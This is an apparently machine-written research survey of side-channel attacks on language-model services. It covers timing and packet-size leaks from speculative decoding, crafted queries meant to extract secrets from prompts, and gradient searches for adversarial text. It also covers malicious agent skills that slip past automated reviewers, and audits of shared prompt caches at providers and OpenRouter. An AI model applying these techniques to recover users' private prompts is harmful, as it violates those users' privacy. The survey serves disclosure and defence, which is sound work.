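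Fairoze and colleagues recovered every two-digit secret they tested from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four digits, they recovered at most 82 percent of the numbers. With eight, they recovered at most 41 percent of individual digits, compared with 10 percent by guessing. Two of the eight models leaked nothing measurable at four digits or more. Even an attacker who could read the whole reply, which reveals far more than delays do, could not reliably recover a number as long as a phone number. Timing attacks may behave differently.

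### Why full access to the models did not help

An attacker with a complete copy of both models should have a better way to search than rewording a question and seeing what happens. It can calculate gradients, which show how each small change to the text would affect the models' output. Researchers had already used gradients to find text that makes language models ignore their safety training. Carlini and Nasr adapted the best-known method for doing this, GCG, to look for text that would make response times depend on the secret.

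Computing a gradient requires a quantity that changes smoothly. Delay doesn't change smoothly, because the target model either accepts a token or rejects it. Carlini and Nasr instead used the difference between the probabilities that the two models gave to a particular answer. A rejection is more likely when this difference is larger.

This worked when the user's message came from a small, known set. The search found suitable text in less than half an hour on one graphics processor. But Carlini and Nasr could not find text that worked reliably across a large range of possible messages, which the hidden number required.

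They had three reasons to expect success. The method had just worked on small sets, text found with gradients for some prompts had worked in other uses on prompts outside the search, and they knew suitable text existed because they had found it by rewording questions. They concluded that the search methods of the time were too weak. The failure is therefore little evidence that the models were safe, especially since an attacker with less access had already succeeded at the same task.

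Gradient methods have since become better at making draft and target models disagree, though for a different purpose. In 2026, three groups published attacks that add text to a prompt to slow speculative decoding and so raise the provider's cost per reply. All three groups had full access to the target model when they searched for the text.

*Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tailored the added text to each prompt. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same text for many prompts. This text raised the average time for a mathematics answer from 26 to 42 seconds, while accuracy fell only from 82.1 to 80.2 percent. It also slowed down news summaries, but ruined them.

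Jones and colleagues searched with a small set of examples for each task, then tested the text on prompts not used in the search. On average, it cut the speed of speculative decoding, relative to the target model alone, by 12 to 37 percent, depending on the task. The largest cut was on news summaries, where speculative decoding went from about 2.1 times the speed of the target model alone to about 1.3 times. In the worst case, news summaries with EAGLE-3, tokens per round fell from 5.68 to 1.77. Most of the slowdown seems to have come from making the target model write strange replies, since most of it disappeared when Jones and colleagues penalised changes to the reply. The exception was the system with a separate draft model, the kind Carlini and Nasr had used, where tokens per round still fell by 12 to 16 percent in one version of the attack.

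Text found with gradients can now affect agreement between the models on prompts it was not designed for, which Carlini and Nasr could not achieve. But slowing down a reply is easier than extracting a secret, which none of the three groups tried to do. To learn something about the user's message, an attacker needs text that makes the models disagree when the predicate is true and agree when it is false. Text that makes them disagree about everything slows every reply by a similar amount, so the attacker learns nothing about what the user wrote.

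### Later work on active attacks

No one appears to have published a replication of either successful experiment, on open-source models or on a commercial service. Several later studies partly overlap with these experiments.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) also studied speculative decoding, but mainly looked at packet sizes. When the target model accepts several drafted tokens, the server sends them together in a larger packet. Wei and colleagues preferred packet sizes because network congestion and server load disturb timings much more. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) therefore classifies their result as a leak through traffic patterns in which timing may play a part.

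Wei and colleagues used crafted inputs in one experiment, on a system that drafts tokens by looking up similar passages in a store of text. By observing which predictions succeeded, they extracted more than 25 tokens a second from the store. The attacker was an ordinary user who could read the replies, and the secret belonged to the system's operator, so the experiment doesn't show that a company could learn what its users wrote.

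*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a set-up in which the user's own device holds the private information and drafts the reply, and a model in the cloud checks the drafts without seeing that information. The researchers planted a six-digit code on the device. The code never appeared in the final answers, but in 5 of 48 sessions all six digits reached the cloud in drafts that the model there rejected. In Carlini and Nasr's experiments, the drafts stayed on the provider's computers, and the attacker could learn only whether the target model had accepted them.

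The study closest to the intermediary's position is *SkillWatermark* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't involve speculative decoding. It examines skills, which are packages of written instructions that people install to help an AI agent with a particular kind of task. Anyone can publish a skill. The assumed attacker writes part of one and watches the user's encrypted traffic, but can't read the conversation. Li and colleagues changed skills so that the agent would behave differently depending on what the user had asked about, in ways that showed up in the traffic. Automated reviewers did not flag the changed skills as malicious, because adapting an answer to the user is normal for a skill.

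Like an intermediary service, this attacker writes instructions that surround someone else's private request. The leak comes from the agent following these instructions, so it doesn't depend on a gap between two models or on how the provider speeds up its system. But the attacker also sees the size and direction of every packet, and much of the signal is in the amount of traffic, so the results don't show how much an attacker could learn from response times alone.

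Li and colleagues recognised 98.8 percent of sessions that used a changed skill and wrongly flagged 8 percent of those that did not. If one session in 100 used a changed skill, only about one alarm in nine would be genuine. An attacker who knew that a particular person had installed the skill would not have this problem. These rates are for detecting the skill's pattern in the traffic, though. Li and colleagues did not measure how accurately an attacker could recover what the user had asked, and left that for future work.

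## Measurements made without crafted queries

Most published measurements of language-model traffic assume a passive attacker, who adds nothing to the user's request. They are still relevant to attacks by an intermediary service, because crafted queries can only work if a model's response times depend on the text it receives. Passive studies test for this dependence, several of them on commercial services.

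Many of these studies combine packet times with packet sizes. The intermediary service in Carlini and Nasr's scenario learns only the times, so the studies' main results can be much better than any it could achieve.

### What packet sizes reveal

When a service sends each token in its own packet, an observer can work out the token's length from the size of the encrypted packet. In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to turn a series of token lengths into a likely sentence. They reconstructed 27 percent of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI agents on company computers. The attack requires packet sizes, so an intermediary service that knew only the delays could not use it.

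Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *NetEcho* that this attack fails when a service puts several tokens into each packet, and they present a method that works better on such traffic. The attacker first uses the app as an ordinary customer would and records the traffic from conversations whose content the attacker knows. When a victim's traffic resembles some of these recordings, a language model writes a reply on the same subject, fitting it to the victim's traffic, including token counts and character lengths. Another model then guesses the question that would have led to that reply, and the process repeats.

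On medical and legal apps, the attack recovered about 70 percent of the information in each conversation on average. A guess counted as successful if it was at least 50 percent similar in meaning to the original, a fairly loose standard. The researchers also examined seven common ways of setting up a language-model app and found full defences in only one.

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) inferred private attributes of users in medical and financial apps with 71 to 92 percent accuracy on an open-source server and 50 to 90 percent on ChatGPT. Like *NetEcho*, their attack used both times and sizes, so these figures reveal little about what an attacker could learn from times alone.

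### Carlini and Nasr's passive tests

Carlini and Nasr used timing alone in most of their passive tests. In one, a simulated user asked an open-source model either for medical advice or for help with a coding task. ChatGPT then played the user for up to eight more turns. A classifier trained on other conversations identified the topic 89.5 to 99.8 percent of the time, depending on how the server sped up the model. Guessing would have been right half the time. Accuracy rose considerably as the conversations got longer.

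The classifier chose between only two topics, which were very different because answers to coding questions contain a lot of predictable code. Medical and legal questions would probably be harder to tell apart.

Before testing commercial models for leaks, Carlini and Nasr checked whether the content of a reply affected its speed. They gave GPT-4 easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program to check whether a number is prime. They timed the first 100 tokens of each reply.

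The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on both. A preview version from January 2024 was 10 percent faster on the easy requests, and the version released that April was twice as fast on them. Carlini and Nasr couldn't see which methods OpenAI was using, but a difference this large is strong evidence that content affected timing on a major commercial service. The difference appeared within a year, presumably because OpenAI had made the model cheaper to run.

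The next test was to tell two known messages apart, one asking the model to generate the first 50 numbers in order and the other asking for 50 random numbers. With GPT-3.5, a classifier trained on the timing of 500 replies correctly identified the message behind 94.7 percent of 500 new ones. It made no mistakes on the replies it was most confident about, which were over half of them. GPT-3.5 was the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models in this test.

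The replies to the two messages began with similar timing. Around the fiftieth token, the ordered list settled into a repeating pattern of a pause followed by two very fast tokens, while the timing of the random list stayed the same. This is close to the easiest possible test, because ordered numbers are among the most predictable kinds of text and random numbers among the least.

The same attack was at first right only 60 percent of the time on Claude 3 Opus, not much better than a coin toss. This was because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, so the gaps between packets no longer matched the gaps between tokens. But each token came wrapped in about 150 bytes of formatting, so the size of a packet revealed how many tokens it held. Accuracy rose to 100 percent once Carlini and Nasr corrected for this.

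An intermediary service that saw only arrival times could not have made that correction, so the relevant figure for it is 60 percent. Grouping the tokens hid most of the signal in this test, though Anthropic may have grouped them for other reasons.

Carlini and Nasr also tested the ChatGPT website, using a program that operated the site as a human user would. Their original classifier did badly there, so they trained a small neural network on both packet times and sizes. From a single reply, it distinguished medical questions from programming questions 79 percent of the time with GPT-4 and 82 percent with GPT-4o. When the model wrote a story in one of ten languages, the network identified the language about 49 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. German, Russian and Chinese were especially easy to recognise.

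These last results may depend heavily on packet sizes. Languages differ in how many bytes they need for each token, and Carlini and Nasr report no accuracy for timing alone on the website. They ruled out the total length of the story as a clue by using only the first 400 packets and discarding shorter replies. For the topic test, they used only 40 questions and sent each one 20 times. They don't say whether the classifier had seen the test questions during training, which would have made them easier to recognise.

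These models are all old, and the timing patterns of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed within about a month of Carlini and Nasr's first measurements. The tests are good evidence that timing revealed something about content in 2024, but not that the same attack would work on a current service.

### More than two possibilities

Telling two messages apart is much easier than picking one out of many. Wei and colleagues directly compared times and sizes using a list of 50 medical questions. They ran an open-source model with EAGLE, a form of speculative decoding, on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The attacker knew the exact list and had recorded the traffic from each question 30 times.

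Packet size is a clue here because the server sends accepted drafts together. To compare packet size with timing, Wei and colleagues changed the server to send each token separately, as ChatGPT did in Carlini and Nasr's tests. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

| Temperature | Packet sizes | Times, quiet server | Times, simulated busy server |
|---|---|---|---|
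| 0.3 | 77.6% | 14.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 | 65.6% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.8 | 44.8% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| 1.0 | 24.0% | 4.8% | 2.8% |

Guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. At the lowest temperature, timing on a quiet server was right seven times as often, but still wrong in about six cases out of seven. On a busy server at the higher temperatures, it was close to useless. The simulated load didn't affect packet sizes because a delay doesn't change how many tokens a packet contains.

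Wei and colleagues tested timing as a rival to their own method, and someone trying harder to make it work might have done better. Timing did no better than guessing when Wei and colleagues used the type of classifier that Carlini and Nasr had used for most of their tests. The choice of messages probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Carlini and Nasr chose two messages that lead to very different replies, while answers to medical questions tend to be similar.

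The 14.4 percent figure also comes from a single reply to each message, so it doesn't rule out an attack that combines many replies, as in Carlini and Nasr's experiment with 1,000 questions.

In these tests the attacker had already recorded the exact question. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, the size-based attack's success rate on three other forms of speculative decoding fell from 90 percent or more to at most 18.8, 20 and 40 percent. In another test, the attacker trained on questions about 50 common diseases without knowing which questions users would ask. It guessed a disease with symptoms similar to the right one 23 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for choosing at random from the list. So an attacker can learn something about questions it has never seen, but much less than about questions it has recorded.

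Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, got better results from timing. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open models. The prompts were divided equally among six kinds of request: summarising, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. Their classifier trained on 48 of the prompts and had to identify the type of the other 12.

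The classifier was right 55.4 percent of the time using only the timing of the replies, compared with 49.1 percent using only packet sizes and 16.7 percent for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 67.4 percent when it used everything observable about the reply. Removing either the times or the sizes lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points, so each contained some information that the other didn't. The classifier most often confused code and mathematics, which often lead to similar step-by-step answers.

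This is some of the best evidence that timing alone can reveal something about an unfamiliar message, but timing revealed only the kind of task, which is less sensitive than the subject. Requests to summarise a medical record and a football report might have the same timing. The test included only ten prompts of each kind, and the researchers ran the models on their own server, without the delays of a busy commercial service.

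Pouryousef and colleagues found that the size of the user's encrypted request alone identified the type of prompt 51.7 percent of the time, because some kinds of prompt in their collection were much longer than others. A classifier that uses the request as well as the reply may therefore be partly measuring prompt length, and this problem could affect other studies too. The figures above exclude the request.

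They also studied teams of AI agents that call a language model many times to complete one task. About 85 percent of the time, a classifier could identify from the traffic which of ten kinds of task a team was working on. Without size information, it relied on features such as pauses, bursts of activity and the direction of the traffic, and was still right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Agents may be easier to recognise than chatbots because one task produces a long series of requests. However, an intermediary service that knew only the response times would have less information than this classifier did.

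### Finding one topic in ordinary traffic

The largest test on commercial services came from Microsoft. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether a classifier could detect a single sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering, in encrypted traffic from 28 models. They wrote 100 versions of the question with the help of a language model and sent each version 100 times. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to every question so that providers could not speed up a reply by reusing stored computation. They tested the classifier on versions of the question that were not in its training data.

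McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are about money laundering, averaged over different levels of sensitivity. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent and random guessing scores about 50. They tried three types of classifier, and the table gives the best result for a selection of models.

| Model and provider | Tokens per message (estimate) | Sizes alone | Times alone |
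|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1 | 100.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 1 | 98.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, Microsoft | 1 | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6 | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google | 18 | 78.5% | 83.4% |
| Nova Pro, Amazon | 1 | 74.9% | 57.6% |

Across all 28 models, the median of these best scores was about 98 percent for sizes and 72 percent for times. Timing therefore contained information on most services, but far less than sizes did. The difference mostly disappeared where the provider sent many tokens in each message. Timing alone did slightly better than sizes alone on all three of Google's models. The two were equal on Claude 3 Haiku, where a classifier that used both scored 91 percent.

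How much a model leaked through timing also depended on the provider's system. GPT-4.1 nano leaked more when Microsoft hosted it (85 percent) than when OpenAI did (78 percent), so an attacker can't assume that a result from one provider will hold for another.

These scores come from a test in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. Such conversations are rare in real traffic, so a much larger share of alarms would be false. Suppose a classifier catches half of the conversations about a topic and wrongly flags one in 100 of the others. If one conversation in ten is about the topic, 85 percent of its alarms are correct, but that falls to about 0.5 percent if only one in 10,000 is.

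McDonald and Bar Or projected how precise their attack would be with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected 100 percent precision when the classifier caught 20 percent of the target conversations. For eight of those 17, precision stayed at 100 percent even when the classifier caught half. The attack did worst on eight other models, with a projected precision of 2.3 percent or less even when the classifier caught only 5 percent of the target conversations.

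The perfect scores are less certain than they sound. The published percentages fit a test with about 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. Scaling up to 10,000 then makes each false alarm count as 4.27. For a classifier that catches half the target conversations, one false alarm in the whole test gives

precision = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) = 10.5 percent.

With no false alarms, the precision is 100 percent, and no result between 10.5 and 100 percent is possible. Several models score exactly 10.5 percent. A test of this size also can't detect very rare errors. A classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 780 would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in the test. If it caught 20 percent of the target conversations, its precision in real traffic would be only 1.5 percent. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their estimates are extrapolations and that real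 traffic may differ from their sample.

The paper gives no projected precision for timing alone, but its other results suggest that it would be poor. Every model with a best overall score below 94 percent had a projected precision of 4 percent or less when the classifier caught one target conversation in ten. Timing alone scored no higher than 85.4 percent on any model. Someone searching a whole country's traffic for a rare topic by timing alone would therefore probably get mostly false alarms. An intermediary service could get a smaller share of false alarms if its product attracted people interested in that topic, as a legal advice app might.

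The target was also narrower than a topic usually is, because all 100 versions asked essentially the same question. A person who asked for help with hiding money might get a very different reply, and the classifier might miss it. But McDonald and Bar Or found that the attack on one model improved with more training data, up to 121,111 recorded conversations. They did not test longer conversations, which might also reveal more.

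### The length of the reply

All of these studies observed a reply as it arrived piece by piece. The method in *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) needs only the total response time, because a longer wait suggests a longer reply even when the provider sends it all at once.

They tested this on tasks where the model sorts a text into one of two classes and then explains its choice. In one task, the model had to decide whether two arguments were similar. Google's open model Gemma 2 tended to write longer explanations when it decided that they were not. The attacker knew the task and the length of the user's input, but not the input itself. It estimated the number of tokens in the reply and compared this with a threshold

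threshold = α × length of input + β.

The threshold depends on the input's length because a longer text often leads to a longer explanation. The attacker chose α and β by sending 200 texts of its own and finding the values that best separated the two classes.

On GPT-4o, hosted on OpenAI's servers, the attack had a success rate of 74.7 percent over the internet. The success rate is the attacker's precision averaged over the two classes, and guessing would give about 50 percent. This is one of the published results closest to the position of an intermediary service. It comes from a commercial model and doesn't use packet sizes from the reply. The service would know the task because it writes the template, but it might not know the length of the user's input, and the study treats knowing that length as an aid to the attack.

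The prompts in this test favoured the attacker. Each included a few worked examples, and the researchers had written longer explanations for the class that the model already tended to explain at greater length. With exact token counts on one version of Gemma 2, the success rate was 63 to 67 percent when the examples for both classes were equally long. Examples that reinforced the model's tendency raised it by about 15 percentage points, and examples that worked against the tendency lowered it to 55 percent. A company that wrote its examples without considering length could end up with any of these success rates.

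Response time was also a poor guide to length on OpenAI's servers. When the researchers ran models on their own machine, the correlation between time and the number of tokens was at least 0.987, where 1 is perfect. On GPT-4o it was 0.370, so length explained only about 14 percent of the variation in response time. Most of the noise seemed to come from OpenAI's servers, because the time per token could more than double between measurements, while network delays varied by only about 30 percent.

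To reduce this noise, the researchers sent their own requests to GPT-4o every minute and used the results to estimate its current speed. Over five days, this was the most reliable of the three methods they compared. It helped most on the fifth day, when it raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points. On days when the service ran steadily, the simpler methods did about as well.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie also used response times to identify the language a user was translating into, with an average precision of 76 to 83 percent on three open models. This required the sizes of the encrypted input and output, so an intermediary service without access to them could not carry out the attack in this form. The attack combined 50 requests from the same user. With exact token counts on one of the models, accuracy was 82.5 percent after 50 requests and 48 percent after one.

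Private information can also affect a reply in less obvious ways. Fairoze and colleagues, who hid numbers in the prompts of commercial models, also tested whether ordinary replies reveal information a model has about its user. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of facts about an invented person and asked it to do routine tasks, such as writing an email. A trained classifier then predicted from the replies whether a particular fact had been in the selection.

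In one email about productivity at work, the classifier correctly detected that the model had information about two books on adoption the person had read, although the email didn't mention them. It detected 63.8 percent of the facts that were present and wrongly reported about 32 percent of those that were absent. If each fact had been equally likely to be present or absent, it would have been right about 66 percent of the time. The test covered only one invented person. Fairoze and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can add text to the conversation can make a model leak far more, including complete Social Security numbers in some trials.

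The attacker again read the replies in these tests. In one further experiment, Fairoze and colleagues gave models a secret digit, told them to protect it, and then sent them 178 requests that real users had written to chatbots. A decoder tried to identify the digit from the length of the replies, which response times could partly reveal.

For GPT-5.4, the length decoder was right 41.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. Removing every digit from the replies before measuring them did not change this figure, so the decoder wasn't simply finding the secret in the text. Decoders that used the writing style or meaning of GPT-5.4's replies did about as badly as guessing, which makes length the clearest clue for that model. On five other models, the length decoder was right between 22.5 and 68.8 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the secrets at random and retrained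 the decoders, they found no significant leak, as expected if the original effect was real.

The experiment used only 80 test cases for each model, so the result for GPT-5.4 could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction. The experiment also depended on an instruction to keep a particular value secret, which most people don't include when they write to a chatbot. In related tests with two-digit numbers, a decoder recovered 64 percent of digits from Claude Opus 4.6 when the instruction was long and emphatic, but did no better than guessing when it was short and casual.

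Fairoze and colleagues measured the length of the text directly instead of timing the replies. An attacker with only the response times would have to estimate the length first, and that estimate would probably often be poor on a busy commercial service, given the weak correlation on GPT-4o. No one appears to have tested whether an attacker could still recover a secret digit from such an estimate.

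## Audits of prompt caches at providers and gateways

Most of the tests described so far measured how fast a model writes its reply. A prompt cache shortens the wait before the reply starts if a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. When several customers share a cache, one of them can send a particular text and learn from a short wait that another customer recently sent it too.

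### How a prompt cache works

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes numbers for each token, called key-value states, and uses them when it processes later tokens. In nearly all chat models, the states for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The first 2,000 tokens of a prompt therefore produce the same states whatever comes after them. A provider can store these states and reuse them for any prompt that starts with the same 2,000 tokens, so the model only has to process the rest. The model still generates a new reply each time, because the cache doesn't store replies.

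A stored prompt can speed up a new one only if the two match from the first token. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a stored prompt, "The quick brown fox jumps", that could speed up "The quick brown fox runs" but not "A quick brown fox jumps". Real caches need much longer matches. OpenAI sets a minimum of 1,024 tokens on its current models and keeps the stored states for at least 30 minutes. Customers pay as little as 5 percent of the normal price for cached tokens. The usage data in each reply includes the number of cached tokens, which can reveal a match, known as a cache hit, without any timing.

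A provider can give each user a separate cache, share one among everyone in an organisation (a group of users with a common bill, such as a company), or share one among all its customers. Sharing within a company carries a small risk, since an employee might detect something the chief executive had sent. If all customers share a cache, any of them can test whether a stranger has sent a particular text.

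### An attacker with an ordinary account

This attacker differs from the one in Carlini and Nasr's scenario because it is another customer of the same service, so it doesn't write the victim's template or need to see the victim's traffic. It sends guesses from its own account and times the replies. Its guesses are about a request that someone else sent earlier, rather than the private input in the same request that a crafted query is about.

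The attacker is also limited to testing whether someone sharing the cache recently sent a prompt that begins with exactly the text it guessed. It can't test for a topic, such as medicine. A hit doesn't identify the sender, although it narrows the possibilities when only a few customers share the cache.

According to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a hit could still show that a company is using a certain confidential template, that a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine, or that someone has been working on a particular document. In each case, the attacker already has the text and learns only that somebody is using it.

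Repeating a test is also a problem. The attacker's own guess goes into the cache, so a second reply may be fast only because the attacker sent the same text a moment ago. In Carlini and Nasr's scenario, by contrast, the attacker can average out noise if the victim's device keeps sending the same message.

### Demonstrations in the laboratory

Researchers have also tried to reconstruct prompts they didn't already have. Most early demonstrations used systems the researchers controlled, and the attacker usually knew a good deal about what the victim might have written.

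*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a timing attack on prompt caches. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack needed more than 200 measurements per token on average, even though the attacker knew what kinds of prompts to expect, had no network delays and could clear the cache between measurements. Gu and colleagues thought attacks of this kind were unlikely to threaten real users at the time.

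*InputSnatch* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combined timing with a trained model that suggested likely prompts, so it depended on the victim writing something fairly predictable. Later papers describe *PromptPeek* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) differently. Sun and colleagues say it exploited how a server schedules requests, on a system whose internals the attacker knew. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) instead describes an attacker who has a list of plausible prompts and compares their response times.

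An attack that works in the laboratory may not work on a commercial service. *CacheSolidarity* (2026), which proposes a safer way to share caches, reports that the strength of the leak depends on the length of the matching text, model size, system load and hardware.

### The 2024 audit of 17 providers

Gu and colleagues tested whether commercial providers were caching prompts and which customers shared the caches. Some providers had announced that they cached prompts, but others might have been doing so without saying so publicly.

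The researchers used two accounts of their own, one as the victim and one as the attacker. For half the measurements, the attacker account sent a long string of random letters that nobody could plausibly have sent before. For the other half, the victim account sent a random string first, and the attacker account then sent one with the same beginning and a different ending. They limited each reply to one token, so the response time was the time to first token. They mixed the two kinds of measurement in random order so that heavy server load would affect both about equally.

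Without a shared cache, the two sets of times should look alike. Gu and colleagues compared them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the share of requests that the provider had answered by each moment. Its result, D, is the largest lead that the prepared requests ever have over the fresh ones:

D = the largest value, over all times t, of (share of prepared requests answered within t − share of fresh requests answered within t)

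If the provider answered 60 percent of the prepared requests within 300 milliseconds but only 20 percent of the fresh ones, D would be at least 0.4. The test works for times that don't follow a bell curve, and a few extremely slow replies barely affect it.

The p-value is the probability of seeing a lead at least this large by chance if there were no caching. With 250 times in each set, it is roughly

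p ≈ e^(−250 × D²).

A lead of 10 percentage points would give a p-value of about 0.08, which is weak evidence. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, which takes a lead of about 27 percentage points. This strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely, but the test can miss a cache that saves only a little time.

The audit ran in September and early October 2024 and found caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of those, customers with no connection to each other shared a cache. At the eighth, Anthropic, only users in the same organisation shared one, which matched its documentation.

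| Provider | Model | Who shared the cache | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicate | Llama 3 8B | All customers | 100% |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 90% |
| Deep Infra | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 84% |
| Microsoft Azure | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 80% |
| OpenAI | text-embedding-3-small | All customers | 78% |
| Fireworks | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 77% |
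| Lepton | Llama 3.1 8B | All customers | 71% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | Same organisation | 84% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | Same organisation | 79% |

Average precision measures how well the times distinguish prepared requests from fresh ones, and guessing would score about 50 percent. The figure for Replicate comes from times reported by the provider's server, which leave out network delays, while the other figures come from times the researchers measured.

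At two of the seven providers, OpenAI and Microsoft, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that software can use to search by meaning, and doesn't write replies. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, and Gu and colleagues found no caching on Microsoft's chat model. The evidence of sharing between strangers on chat models therefore comes from the other five providers, all running a small open Llama model. The main audit covered only one chat model at each provider. Further tests at Fireworks found caching on every Llama model tried, across several sizes, but the audit provides little evidence about larger models at the other companies.

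At Replicate, every prepared request was faster than every fresh one, which gave the lowest p-value possible with 250 times in each set. The times overlapped at the other providers, partly because a provider may run many servers with separate caches. In one series of 25 identical requests to OpenAI's embedding model, six took between 32 and 39 milliseconds and the other 19 took between 76 and 280. The tenth request was the first fast one. A request seems to have been fast only when it happened to reach a server that had already processed the same text.

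Detection therefore depended on how many times the victim sent a prompt. One request was enough to reveal sharing at Replicate, Perplexity and Fireworks, but Deep Infra and Lepton took five. On the embedding model, the test failed to detect sharing after one or five requests but succeeded after 25. A template an app sends thousands of times a day should be easier to detect on such a system than a personal message someone sends once.

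In further tests at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate, the attacker's accuracy was fairly stable for prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens, but below that it fell towards chance as prompts got shorter. It also fell when less of the prompt matched. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size at Fireworks, although *CacheSolidarity* lists it among the factors that matter.

The negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones. DeepSeek openly used a cache, and its usage data confirmed cache hits during the audit, but the response times showed no significant difference. Some of the other eight providers where the audit found nothing may also have had caches. The list is also out of date. Mistral's *Prompt caching* now explains how to use a cache, and OpenRouter's *prompt caching* lists automatic caching at Groq and on Google's newer Gemini models.

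In October 2024, Gu and colleagues told the providers what they had found and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. The researchers know of at least five providers that made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI had fixed its embedding model by the time the paper came out, and now says that organisations do not share caches.

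### Gateways that pool their customers

Separating caches by organisation protects customers only if each organisation is a single customer. A gateway such as OpenRouter forwards requests from many customers to many model providers, normally using its own accounts with those providers. Everyone who uses the gateway may then look like one organisation to the provider. This can expose the gateway's customers to each other, even though the gateway itself is not attacking anyone.

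In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether a prompt from one account sped up a similar prompt from the same account or a different one. The tests ran at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between November 12 and December 8, 2025, and reached each provider by three routes: directly, through OpenRouter with OpenRouter's own credentials, and through OpenRouter with the customer's own key. This made six scenarios for each provider, with 250 pairs of measurements in each.

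Fahey used the same statistical test as Gu and colleagues, with the same threshold of 10⁻⁸. The p-values for prompts from two different accounts were:

| Provider | Direct access | OpenRouter's credentials | Customer's own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 0.61 | 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.61 |
| Groq | 0.0083 | 0.0017 | 0.69 |
| OpenAI | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

Timing revealed cache sharing between customers only at Fireworks. When requests used OpenRouter's credentials, an earlier prompt from a different customer reduced the average wait at Fireworks from 428 to 386 milliseconds. This 42-millisecond reduction was the same as when a single account sent both prompts directly to Fireworks.

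Fahey detected sharing at the other two providers from the usage data. In every Groq reply that included a count of cached tokens, more than 90 percent of the matching text had come from the cache. At OpenAI, this was true of only 12 of 250 replies (4.8 percent). Fahey's rule was to count a result as positive only if more than half of the replies showed a hit, and the OpenAI result falls far short. But the prompts were random, so even a few hits are hard to explain without some sharing. The rate may have been low because OpenAI keeps its caches on individual machines, and a request can use only the cache on the machine it reaches.

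With direct access or a customer's own key, neither the timing nor the usage data showed any cache sharing between accounts. For OpenAI, the usage data is the better evidence, because the timing test failed to detect its cache even within a single account.

An attacker who looked only at Groq's average times would have drawn the wrong conclusion in both tests. When one account sent both prompts directly, requests with a cached beginning took longer on average (766 milliseconds) than those without (460 milliseconds). Between two separate accounts, the usage data showed no sharing, yet the prepared requests were faster on average, at 292 milliseconds against 432.

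Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025 and sent a draft of the paper in December. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, but did not respond after Fahey sent an invitation. As of December 1, 2026, OpenRouter's page on prompt caching explained how customers can get more cache hits and save money, without mentioning whether they share caches with other customers. (OpenRouter did drop three providers in November 2026, but over the theft of prompts, as Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports.)

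The sharing had not ended by the summer of 2026. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on one OpenRouter route and found that a prompt from one account produced a cache hit for another in all five trials with OpenRouter's credentials and in none of five with customers' own keys. They then looked at 28 of the most heavily used models on OpenRouter, all with unpublished weights. They found sharing between accounts on 12 models. They found none on a 13th, but could properly test only one of its routes. Results for 11 more were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four.

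Fahey's comparison could not isolate the cause of the sharing. Using a customer's own key changes who owns the account with the provider, but it may also change the route a request takes and the computing capacity it uses. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled experiment, in which they sent requests directly to one provider and separately varied the provider account and a label in the request that influences which cache the provider checks. Two customers shared a cache in all five trials where the account and label were both the same, and in none of the ten where either differed. The trials were assigned at random, and a difference this clear between two groups of five would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

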